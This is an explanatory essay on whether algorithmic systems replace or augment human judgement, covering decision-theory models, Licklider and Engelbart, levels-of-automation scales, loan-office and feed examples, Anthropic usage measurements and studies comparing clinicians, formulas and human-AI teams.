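# Augmentation versus automation of human judgement by algorithmic systems

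## What does it mean to replace judgement or to amplify it?

Banks, hospitals, welfare offices and social media companies use software for work that once depended on a person's judgement. Automation means that the software makes the judgement in the person's place, while augmentation means that it helps the person judge better. The distinction goes back at least to 1960 and matters most for two kinds of program. Decision systems make or advise on decisions about cases, such as diagnoses, loans or benefits. Recommender systems select and order items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular person.

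Judgement means weighing evidence and goals to reach a conclusion that no fixed rule determines in advance. Adding up a year of receipts takes no judgement, whereas deciding whether to lend to a baker with a short credit history but a good location takes quite a lot.

Suppose the baker asks a small bank for $10,000. The bank employs a loan officer and owns a scoring model, a statistical program that uses past loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. It could combine the two in several ways. In a deciding version, the application goes straight to the model, which grants or refuses the loan, and the officer at most hears about it afterwards. In an advising version, the officer opens the file and sees "refuse" at the top with a score beside it, and she can accept or reject that advice. In an exploring version, the software gathers the bakery's accounts, plots the takings month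 by month, and shows how forty earlier loans to similar shops turned out. If the officer asks what a rent rise would do, it recalculates the cash flow. She then decides without a recommendation from the software.

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, took this sort of choice apart. Somebody has to choose an action x (lend or refuse) without knowing the state of the world θ (the baker will repay or default). A prediction is a signal s that sharpens the odds on θ. Every pairing of an action with a state has a payoff, u(x, θ), and the decision is the choice of the action with the highest expected payoff:

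maximise over x: ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Here F(θ | s) is the probability distribution over states after the signal arrives. The standard theory takes u as known, but in the model by Agrawal and his co-authors, judgement is the effort of finding out what u is. Their example is a bank looking at a card payment that may be fraudulent. Unless the bank is certain either way, it needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to let a thief through, as well as how likely fraud is.

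Suppose the bank gains $1,000 if the baker repays and loses $6,000 if he defaults. If the probability of default is p, the bank should lend when 1,000(1 − p) is greater than 6,000p, that is, when p is below one in seven, or about 14%. A credit union, owned by its members, might value a surviving local shop at another $500, which raises its cut-off to 20%. The bank would refuse an applicant with a predicted default risk of 17%, while the credit union would lend to the same applicant. The version of the system that decides therefore still relies on a judgement about payoffs, which whoever chose the cut-off made once for every future applicant.

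This use of the word is narrower than the everyday one, which also includes weighing evidence, such as deciding whether the baker or the roadworks outside caused last year's loss. An earlier paper by the same economists, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, is closer to the everyday meaning. In it, people exercise judgement when nobody can write the objective down in code. In the paper's model, people also hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them, which should worry anyone who expects people and machines to divide the work well without intervention.

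Both papers rely on the assumption that only a person can work out the payoffs. In 2019 the economists defended it by arguing that, apart from some rudimentary experiments, no AI at the time could infer what a person values. That defence looks weaker now because recommender systems constantly estimate what people value, though it is unclear how accurate those estimates are.

Automation is a design in which the system makes the judgement instead of the person. Augmentation is a design in which the person makes the judgement and the system improves their ability to make it. Engineers often use "automation" more broadly. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, defines it as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. By that definition, the exploring version automates a great deal, since somebody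 used to plot those takings by hand. It still counts as augmentation here because it leaves the judgement to the person.

The advising version is the hard one to classify. The officer formally makes the decision, but if she has four minutes per file and accepts every score, the judgement comes from the model and she only passes it on. People disagree about whether the distinction between the two designs holds in cases like hers. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, avoid part of this difficulty by treating advice as a separate category. They sort medical AI into autonomy, assistance and augmentation, which closely match the three loan offices. Assistance gives the doctor a diagnosis or recommendation to accept or reject. Augmentation helps with the reasoning itself, for instance by laying out several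 possible treatments with the good and bad consequences of each. They consider "decision support" a misnomer for most existing tools, because a ready-made conclusion competes with the doctor's own thinking. They argue from psychology and from the difficulties of diagnosing sepsis in children, and did not run a trial comparing the designs.

Other writers use the terms more loosely. For *In Search of Clarity* (2024), Alfieri, De Sanctis and colleagues searched five years of literature across all disciplines for work on augmenting or replacing humans with AI. They found 511 papers and kept the 24 that discussed the ideas in any depth. These papers shared no definition of either term, but they tended to treat augmentation as good and replacement as suspect, except for repetitive chores. Alfieri and her colleagues rejected that attitude, and they seem right to. One of their cases is a device that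 replaces a carer's hands and gives people with disabilities more independence by letting them feed themselves. Augmentation as defined also need not improve decisions, since a loan officer with excellent charts may still lend to the wrong people.

### Two proposals from the early 1960s

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that a person and a computer should think through a problem together, when using a computer still meant explaining the problem to a programmer and coming back the following week. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent it searching for information, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise,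 but no two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent hours converting the figures to a common measure, and then saw the answer within seconds.

Licklider based his division of labour on a diary of one man, which he admitted was thin evidence. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria, evaluate what the machine produced, and handle the rare situations for which the program had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, retrieve records, draw graphs, and do the other clerical work that fills the time between decisions. It could also make elementary assessments of a proposed course of action where the statistics were good enough, and do as much diagnosis and pattern-matching as was profitable, though with "a clearly secondary status" in those areas. Credit scoring is this kind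 of pattern-matching, and in the version of the loan office where the system makes the decision, the function Licklider considered secondary has become the whole job.

He distinguished his proposal from two other arrangements, whose names he took or adapted from an earlier writer, North. In "mechanically extended man", the person supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine extends the person's reach or eyesight. "Humanly extended machines" result when designers try to automate everything and fail. The people who remain do what the designers could not automate, and are there "more to help than to be helped". Whatever her job title, an officer who scans documents for the scoring model and telephones applicants when a box is blank works inside a humanly extended machine.

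Licklider did not think the partnership would last for ever. He expected machines to outdo the brain at most things eventually, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". A study group for the US Air Force had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. His case for augmentation rests on the relative abilities of people and machines, so it weakens with each function that machines come to do better. He did not make a case based on whose goals are at stake, which would not weaken as machines improved.

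Two years later, Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) gave the idea its lasting name. Engelbart defined augmenting someone's intellect as increasing their capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their own purposes, and solve it. He illustrated this with a fictional architect working with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect, who already has some layouts in mind, marks out an excavation on a hillside, specifies the thickness of the walls, moves the structure, and looks at it again from the road. He wants to be sure that glare from the windows will not blind drivers, and the clerk works out that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The clerk gives the architect a fact he could hardly have got on his own, but it does not propose another window, and he decides what to do.

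Licklider divided the work between two unlike partners, whereas Engelbart wanted to improve a single system made up of a person and their artefacts, language, methods and training. He saw no sharp break between a computer and a pencil in this respect, since people had long used such means to extend their abilities. Any complicated work, such as writing an important memo, breaks down into smaller processes. Some happen in the head, a device performs others, and most mix the two. What Engelbart called the executive capability sits above these processes and calls up the right one at the right moment, drawing on habit, strategy, intuition and even prejudice. The architect uses it throughout, for example to decide when to leave the excavation and start on the walls.

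Engelbart hesitated over the phrase "intelligence amplification", which he credited to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, because he did not aim to make individual people more intelligent. He accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system. Training is one of his four means of augmentation, so a bank officer who receives the exploring software but is not taught to use it is not yet much augmented. Neither Engelbart nor Licklider had a working system to measure, and Engelbart presented his architect as a fictional example.

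### Levels and stages

Both men were describing an ideal, but engineers who had to build something needed a way to describe partly automated machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remote-controlled vehicles for underwater work. A fully independent robot was out of reach, so they asked how much of each decision a computer could usefully take on. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that people then tended to think of a system as either automated or not, and that the levels were meant to counter this. The levels are usually quoted in a shortened form. The loan examples in the right-hand column are additions.

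| Level | What the computer does | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | No officer ever sees the file |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The officer sees only the cases that the program flags |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The officer can look up a decision afterwards |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The officer gets a notice of every decision |
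| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless she stops it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | She clicks "agree" and the letter goes out |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | "Refuse" stands at the top of the file |
| 3 | Narrows the choice down to a few | The program offers two or three sets of loan terms |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | The program lists every loan the bank could make |
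| 1 | Offers no help | The officer works from a paper file |

The deciding version of the loan office is between level 7 and level 10, depending on what the officer is told. The advising version is at level 4, or level 5 if her click sends the letter. The exploring version fits the scale badly. It suggests no action, which would put it at level 1 or 2, near the paper file, but its software does hours of work that the officer would have to do herself with the paper file.

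*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this with a refinement. It splits the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and lets each have its own level of automation, so we can now distinguish the three loan offices properly.

| Stage | Deciding version | Advising version | Exploring version |
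|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: software collects the records | High: software collects the records | Fairly high: software fetches records, and the officer asks for more |
| Analysing it | High: the model computes a default risk | High: the model computes a default risk | Medium: software plots and compares, and the officer interprets |
| Selecting a decision | High: the model applies a cut-off | Medium: the model proposes, and the officer accepts or rejects | Low: the officer decides |
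| Carrying it out | High: software pays out or refuses | Low or medium: software acts once the officer agrees | Low or medium: software acts on the officer's instruction |

Advising and exploring differ mostly in the middle two rows. A bank can automate the first and last stages as much as it likes and still leave the judgement to its officer. Sokol and colleagues gave much the same advice for hospitals 25 years later, recommending that designers choose the degree of automation separately for each activity.

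The ten levels have held up less well. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) found that the original table in the 1978 report ran to three pages, described what both the human and the computer do, and covered only "a single elemental decisive step". Later users dropped the human's column and applied the list to whole jobs. But lending to a baker involves several decisions, including whether to ask for another year of accounts, whether to offer a smaller sum, and whether to wait. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the levels, and in his later book he denied that he and Verplank ever meant them as guidance for designers.

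Johnson and colleagues also doubted that the levels run in order from less machine control to more. If the computer filters the options as it fetches them, and the person has no other way of finding out what exists, it is unclear whether fetching the options or choosing among them gives more power over the result. This is a minor concern in a loan office, but it is the normal situation in a social media feed.

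### What deserves attention

A recommender system also makes judgements, though less obviously than a system that refuses loans. When someone opens a feed, the system gathers candidates, perhaps a few hundred posts out of millions, from accounts the person follows and from others that similar people liked. For each candidate, a model predicts the probability of each response, such as a like or a comment. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results into a score, and ranks the posts by score. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a comment for 5. A sister's holiday photograph, with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, scores 0.15. A stranger's political quarrel, with chances of 4% and 3%, scores 0.19 and ranks first. If a comment counts for only 1, the photograph ranks first, by 0.11 to 0.07, even though the predictions are the same. The weights play the same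 role as the payoffs in the loan office. They amount to a view of what deserves a person's attention, a judgement that readers used to make for themselves or leave to an editor.

The feed could be rated level 3 on the ten-level scale, where the machine narrows down a selection, because the reader still chooses which post to open. But in choosing what to show, the feed is near the top of the scale, because it acts before the reader sees anything and does not normally report what it left out.

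Lending and ranking both raise the questions of who should judge each case and who should set the goal. The officer or the model could judge the baker's application, and the reader or the ranking algorithm could choose between the photograph and the quarrel. Setting the goal means deciding how much wrongly refusing the baker should count, or how many likes a comment is worth. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. A bank could let its model handle every application and still ask borrowers how much a wrongful refusal should count, or it could leave every application to its officers and tell them to consider only profit.

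## Can the two be told apart in practice?

The three loan offices are easy to compare because each has one officer, one applicant and one decision. Most real software does several jobs for several kinds of people, and it changes from year to year. Some economists and management scholars doubt that "automation" and "augmentation" are useful labels for such software. Whether they are right matters because other economists want AI research to favour augmentation.

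One of these is Erik Brynjolfsson, who warns of a "Turing Trap". The name comes from Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Brynjolfsson argues that researchers who use human performance as their benchmark end up building substitutes for people, and that the resulting automation concentrates wealth and power. He blames the choice of benchmark rather than the technology itself, and proposes benchmarks for systems that do things people could never do alone. Daron Acemoglu, another economist, similarly argues that developers have mostly automated teachers' tasks, such as grading, when they could have helped teachers adapt their material to each pupil. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) set out both men's arguments in *The Turing Transformation* and then dispute them.

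### One program, two drivers

They object that the same program can replace one person and help another. London taxi drivers typically study for three or four years to pass a test on the city's streets called the Knowledge, and until fairly recently nobody could compete with them at finding the way. A free phone app now copies the skill they trained for, and their wages have fallen. But the app also lets almost anyone with a car carry passengers. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times that number drove for Uber alone.

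A small model in the same paper shows how this can happen. A job consists of a hard task and an easy one, and output is the smaller of the two amounts: Y = min(y₁, y₂). Only skilled workers can do the hard task well. Each skilled worker has two hours, spends one on each task, and produces 1. If an AI takes over the hard task at a cost of c per unit, all workers, skilled or not, can spend both hours on the easy one. Splitting the job loses a fraction β of the output, because a person who does both tasks learns from the combination. That leaves at most 2(1 − β)(1 − c) per worker for wages.

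With illustrative values of β = 0.4 and c = 0.3, this comes to 0.84. A skilled worker who used to earn 1 is worse off, while an unskilled worker who could earn only 0.6 elsewhere is better off. If there are two unskilled workers for every skilled one, total wages in the trade rise from at most 1 to as much as 2.52. If all the workers are skilled, wages of 1 fall to 0.84 and no worker gains, which is Brynjolfsson's trap. Because the AI is identical in both cases, examining it cannot show whether it helps workers, which depends on who else is looking for a job.

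The objection applies to tasks as well as people. In *Do we want less automation?* (2023), the same three economists wrote that automation and augmentation "are not polar opposites", because automating some tasks can augment labour elsewhere, as in the exploring version of the loan office.

This is a good reason not to classify whole technologies as augmenting or automating, or to tell laboratories to avoid automation as such. It is a weaker objection to distinguishing between augmenting and automating judgement, because in the model a worker is augmented if they earn more. An Uber driver who follows the app's directions has gained a job, but the app still chooses the route. Another driver might look at the same map, remember that a school is about to let out, and take a different street. She has made the judgement herself, with the app's help. It is usually possible to tell who chose a particular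 route, even though navigation software as a whole can't be classified as automating or augmenting.

The labels "augmentation" and "automation" work only once someone has specified which person and which judgement they refer to. This leaves room for abuse, because a bank can call its whole lending process augmentation on the grounds that an officer signs the letters. The judgement specified should be the one that matters to the loan applicant, which is whether to grant the loan.

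### When experts train their replacement

Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, raise the different difficulty that augmentation often turns into automation. At JP Morgan Chase, experienced human-resources managers spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of job applicants' performance, and removed those that were statistically biased or socially objectionable. The bank then let the system assess candidates without the managers. At the fragrance company Symrise, software searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between types of customer and combinations of ingredients, and master perfumers confirmed, rejected or refined what it found. After two years the company let the system generate ideas for new formulas by itself. Both companies used the judgements that experts had made with the system's help to automate the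 task.

Automation also created new tasks that people and the system do together. Symrise's perfumers now enter a customer's wishes into the system, adjust them after seeing the results, and choose one of the proposed formulas. They then use the software to try out different doses, sometimes over hundreds of rounds. A task can also move from automation back to augmentation. If a bank starts to need people with data-science skills, predictors drawn from its past employees will mislead it, and managers have to get involved again to rework them.

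Raisch and Krakowski call this a paradox, which seems too strong. They concede that an organisation chooses one approach or the other for a given task at a given time, and changing approach later does not make the two hard to tell apart. Their cases, two companies described from press accounts, do show that the label "augmentation" or "automation" needs a date, because a company's approach can change. They also show that a company's promise to augment its experts is not much of a guide to what it will do with what it learns from them.

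The change can be quick. The share of AI research and development at the AI company Anthropic that was led by its model Claude rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% by August, as Mint reported in *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* (2026). Leading here means doing a task from end to end under supervision. Raisch and Krakowski had expected people to stay involved in complex managerial work for the foreseeable future, partly because a machine could do only the task it had been trained for. That reason no longer holds now that there are general-purpose models. Another of their reasons, that somebody has to set the objectives and take responsibility, has held up better.

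### Why failed automation makes a bad collaborator

Autor and Manyika (2025), an economist and a Google executive, give the most direct defence of the distinction in *A Better Way to Think About AI*. They agree that products mix automation and augmentation. A word processor lays out the text automatically while the writer decides what to say, and a car with an automatic gearbox may also warn its driver about the blind spot. But they maintain that AI can't automate and collaborate "at the same time in the same task".

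Their argument rests on whether each kind of tool requires expertise of its user. An automation tool is meant to remove that need, whereas a collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope, is useless to someone without expertise. The designer of an automation tool can therefore leave out features an expert would want, such as the reasons for a conclusion or a way to challenge it. Nobody misses these features if the tool almost never fails, but if it fails now and then, an expert has to step in without them.

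Autor and Manyika's main example is CheXpert, a program for reading chest X-rays that outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists in one experiment. Its designers built it to read scans as a radiologist does, but it had no access to the medical histories and conversations that radiologists also rely on. A doctor who disagreed with an estimate couldn't find out what it was based on or add what the program had missed. Doctors could only take the program's estimate or keep their own, and they often chose badly. They overrode confident predictions, and gave up better judgements of their own when the predictions were uncertain. Autor and Manyika write that the doctors' accuracy declined, but they quote a milder finding from the study, that access to the predictions did not improve performance on average.

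In a worse case, from aviation, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, and the autopilot disengaged, as designed. The pilots, who had little recent practice at flying by hand, suddenly had to control the aircraft while facing at least nineteen warning and caution messages. The plane could still fly, but they stalled it and did not recover. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows speed, pitch and direction in the pilot's line of sight. If the display freezes during a landing, there is no sudden handover, because the pilot is already flying. They report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres with these displays than with automatic landing. That fits their argument, although airlines may use the two in different conditions.

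For the same reason, an error rate that is acceptable in one design can be unacceptable in the other. A program that is right nine times out of ten would be far too unreliable to control a lift, but it could provide a very good second opinion if the user had some way of spotting its mistakes.

Autor and Manyika recommend collaboration where a person still has to catch the machine's failures, not because they think it is better in itself. Full automation suits a lift, for example. They expected the need for a person to remain usual for most of the next decade. The rise in Claude's share of research at Anthropic makes that forecast the weakest part of the case, but the reasoning about failed automation doesn't depend on it.

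They also accept that the outcome depends partly on how someone uses a tool. A loan officer who sees "refuse" at the top of the file might weigh it against the accounts on Monday and just click "agree" on a busy Friday. The same software would then augment her judgement one day and replace it another. Brynjolfsson is right that designers have a choice, but they can only make it easier or harder for the officer to judge the case herself, and cannot ensure that she does.

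### Counting conversations

Anthropic has tried to measure augmentation and automation on a large scale. For its Economic Index, a Claude model reads samples of users' anonymised conversations with Claude and sorts most of them into five patterns. The loan-office examples are not from the Index.

| Pattern | What the user does | Example | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with little back-and-forth | "Write the refusal letter" | Automation |
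| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and sends corrections as needed | "Now make it less blunt" | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task jointly with Claude | Reworking a cash-flow forecast over several rounds | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | "How do bakeries usually go bust?" | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for comments on their own work | "Check my assessment for mistakes" | Augmentation |

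*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 52% of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, counted as augmentation in November 2025 and 45% as automation. Automation had been ahead in August. In the API, through which businesses build Claude into their own software, about three-quarters of the November traffic was automation. Anthropic's March 2026 edition found that automation had fallen sharply in the API. The newest overall figure for Claude.ai is an augmentation share of 53% in February 2026, given by PPC Land, a marketing trade site. Anthropic's June edition has no overall share in its main text.

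A bare majority of chats is weak support for the claim in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that the November data show AI mostly helping people do their jobs. The support is weaker still because only 46% of Claude.ai use was for work.

The bigger problem is that the five patterns describe the form of an exchange, not who made the judgement. Anthropic gives the example of "Translate this paragraph into French", which counts as automation although it leaves Claude little to decide. Conversely, someone who asks whether a lump on their neck needs a doctor, and then does whatever the answer recommends, has had a "learning" conversation, which counts as augmentation. A transcript also cannot show whether the loan officer read the finished assessment before she signed it.

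The number of rounds is a poor guide too. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the ordinary chat and office products. In Claude Code, a tool in which Claude carries out many steps on its own, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. But a person can put the whole argument of an article into one prompt, or use 13 rounds only to make requests such as "shorter" and "try again".

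The label may also depend on how the log divides the work, which makes the economists' objection about levels of description a practical problem. The API data consist of single requests and responses, some from the middle of a longer session, and Claude Code splits one piece of programming into many small requests. A programmer who spends an afternoon going back and forth with the agent can therefore appear in the data as a series of separate tasks.

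A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined more directly who decides. A model listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each to Claude or to the user. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This method comes much closer to measuring judgement, but it can't distinguish a user who approves Claude's plan after a glance from one who thinks about it for an hour if the transcripts look alike.

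The same study suggests that users who delegate may still be thinking about the task. People who showed expert knowledge of the task set off about 12 actions with each prompt, compared with five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often. They could hand over more because they knew what to ask for and what to check. In the March data, however, people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely to hand over whole tasks and more likely to work through them with it.

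### Three questions to ask of a tool

A better test is to name a person and a judgement, then ask who settles the case and who sets the goal, as with lending and ranking, and whether the person's ability to make the judgement without the tool grows or shrinks. Many ordinary tools count as augmentation by one of these answers and automation by another, so a single label doesn't fit them.

| Tool | Who settles the case | Who sets the goal | The person's own ability |
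|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker that underlines | The writer | Mostly the writer | May grow a little |
| Route planner | Usually the app | The driver picks the destination, the app the default route | Probably shrinks, or never develops |
| Ranked feed | The system chooses what appears, the reader what to open | The platform | Unclear |
| AI agent with a broad instruction | Mostly the agent | The person in outline, the agent in detail | Depends on what the person still does |

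The spell-checker comes closest to augmentation on all three counts, though most spelling follows fixed rules and takes little judgement. Unusual surnames and dialect in a character's speech do require some. The spell-checker underlines the word and leaves the choice to the writer, who may learn something from it. Autocorrect uses much the same dictionary but changes the word before she notices, so she learns nothing.

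Agrawal and his co-authors use the route planner as an example of automation, while Autor and Manyika liken it to the head-up display, which they call a pure collaboration tool. They are thinking of different judgements. The app helps a driver to know where she is and what lies ahead, and if she follows its directions, it also determines her route. She still gets to the airport as she wanted, but she may lose her knowledge of the city. That loss is acceptable for somebody who only wants to catch a plane, but a trainee taxi driver would be giving up the skill she is trying to learn.

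For technologies such as the ranked feed, Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* replaces the labels "augmentation" and "automation" with four: technology can augment people, configure their choices, simulate their judgement or replace it. On this account, a recommender system both simulates a person's taste and configures what they can choose from, which describes a feed better than either of the usual labels. The essay also argues that choosing among ready-made options weakens the habit of deliberating, which is plausible, but it offers no measurements. The clearest difference between a feed and the route planner is that a driver enters a destination, while the reader of an ordinary feed has nowhere to enter a goal.

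Suppose that an office manager tells an AI agent to cut the firm's running costs by a tenth. She has set the goal only in outline, so the agent will make any judgements about payoffs that her instructions don't cover, such as whether a cheaper cleaning contract is worth a dirtier kitchen. She could make these judgements herself by reviewing everything the agent does, if she had the time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Just reading everything their agents wrote would have taken non-technical staff half the working week. Many employees had started building tools to monitor the agents instead.

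The effect on the manager's own ability is harder to judge. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for the June edition of the Economic Index, 68% reported that they were learning more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to report this as anyone else. These were self-assessments, and Anthropic accepts that skills could still be eroding. The manager may come to understand the firm's costs better than before if she reads the agent's comparison of suppliers and argues with it, but seeing only the total would teach her little beyond the fact that it went down.

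## Do people with machines decide better than machines alone?

A person with a good tool does not reliably do better than the tool alone, which makes it harder to argue for leaving judgement to people. Researchers began comparing people with formulas in the 1920s, long before anyone could consult a formula on a screen while deciding, and the people did badly.

### The clinician and the formula

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 prisoners released on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than the count did, but they were much worse at predicting failure and left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical,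 Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believed this was the earliest comparison of its kind. In a 1943 comparison, college counsellors predicted first-year students' grades after reading an eight-page form, a stack of test results and an interviewer's notes, and then meeting each student. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

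The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such studies in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction "clinical" if a person combined the evidence in their head and "statistical" if a fixed rule combined it. The rule did at least as well in every study. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had 136 studies, on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted a study as a win only if the gap was large enough to matter, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The rule won 64, the clinicians won 8, and the other 64 were close to a tie. The clinicians' eight wins had no subject or profession in common, and in most of the 136 studies the clinicians had more information than the rule. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the full report of this work by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the rules' average advantage at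 about 10%.

Clinicians therefore tied with the formula as often as they lost to it, so the formula's advantage was smaller than people sometimes take from this literature. Grove and Meehl favoured the formula when the two tied because it is usually cheaper. Meehl had once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

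These studies compared a person with a formula, and many clinicians objected that in practice they used both. Grove and Meehl replied that this is impossible when the two disagree. If the formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school still has to admit him or turn him away. So the value of keeping a person involved depends heavily on whether that person knows when to overrule the formula.

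Meehl gave an example of when a person with a machine should decide better than the machine alone. An equation gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then somebody learns that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Any sensible person would abandon the 84% estimate, but the equation would still give it, because no researcher would have thought to include hip casts.

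Clinicians liked the broken-leg example because it seemed to justify overruling the formula whenever a case looked special. Grove and Meehl answered with arithmetic. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make yes-or-no predictions about the same 100 cases and agree on 80. On the other 20, exactly one of them is right. If the clinician is right on more than 10 of those, she is more accurate than the formula overall, because the two score the same on the 80. Since clinicians are hardly ever more accurate than the formula, they can't usually be right when they disagree with it.

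That argument is sound, but it lumps all disagreements together, as Grove and Meehl acknowledged. A clinician may disagree with a formula because she has noticed a hip cast, or because she weighs the same facts differently from one day to the next. Suppose 4 of the 20 disagreements are broken-leg cases and she is right about all of them, but she is right about only 5 of the other 16. She is then right about 9 of the 20, and the formula is right about 11. If she overruled the formula only in the broken-leg cases, the two together would be right about 15. Grove and Meehl recommended something like this, a high threshold for overruling, though in 1996 they knew of no study that had tried it.

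It is hard to tell when a person has good reason to overrule an algorithm. A hip cast is an easy case, because anyone can see it and knows it will keep the wearer home that evening. A loan officer who hears that an applicant's bakery burned down last night also has a good reason. If she only finds the baker a little evasive, she probably doesn't, though it may feel much the same to her.

### What happened when people got the machine's advice

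In more recent experiments, people see a machine's output and can use it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured people alone, the machine alone and the two together. They found 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

An effect size puts results from different experiments on one scale, which is necessary because one experiment may count correct answers while another rates the quality of an essay. Vaccaro and colleagues used a version called Hedges' g:

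g = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, and the full formula adds a small correction for small samples. Suppose loan officers without help correctly classify an average of 70 out of 100 old applications, with a standard deviation of 10. If officers with a scoring model average 75, then g is 0.5. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, regardless of what is at stake.

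| Person with machine, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, deciding tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creating tasks only | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the machine was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

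The top row shows the gain over the unaided person, which Vaccaro and colleagues call "human augmentation". The second row shows synergy, meaning that the pair does better than either member alone, and on average there was none. Both results can hold because, when the machine is better than the person, its advice can improve the person's decisions most of the way to its own level, while the person's remaining mistakes keep the pair below that level.

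The last two rows differ the most. One of the underlying experiments used the same design and similar participants for several tasks, and in two of them the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, barely better than chance. With the AI's help they reached 69%, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. People alone classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, and with the AI's help they reached 90%, well above what either achieved alone.

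Meehl's arithmetic applies here too. Per hundred answers in the hotel review task, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the bird task, they corrected 17 more per hundred than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits both results, but it is a guess because skill was not randomly assigned. People seem to add most on tasks where they least need the machine's help, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep a person in charge as machines improve.

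The evidence for a difference between deciding and creating tasks is weaker. Deciding meant choosing from a fixed set of options, and creating meant producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creating tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which the machine can do while the person supplies the idea. In most deciding tasks, by contrast, person and machine both worked out a complete answer and the person then chose. Only three experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance, too few to show whether that helps. Showing people the machine's confidence level or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average.

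This evidence is mostly about one design. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting input from an algorithm, which is close to the advising version of the loan office. The exploring version could hardly have been included, because Vaccaro and colleagues needed a score for the machine alone, and software that never reaches a decision has none. Their result is a good reason to doubt that showing people a machine's answer combines the strengths of both, but it barely tests Engelbart's architect and his clerk.

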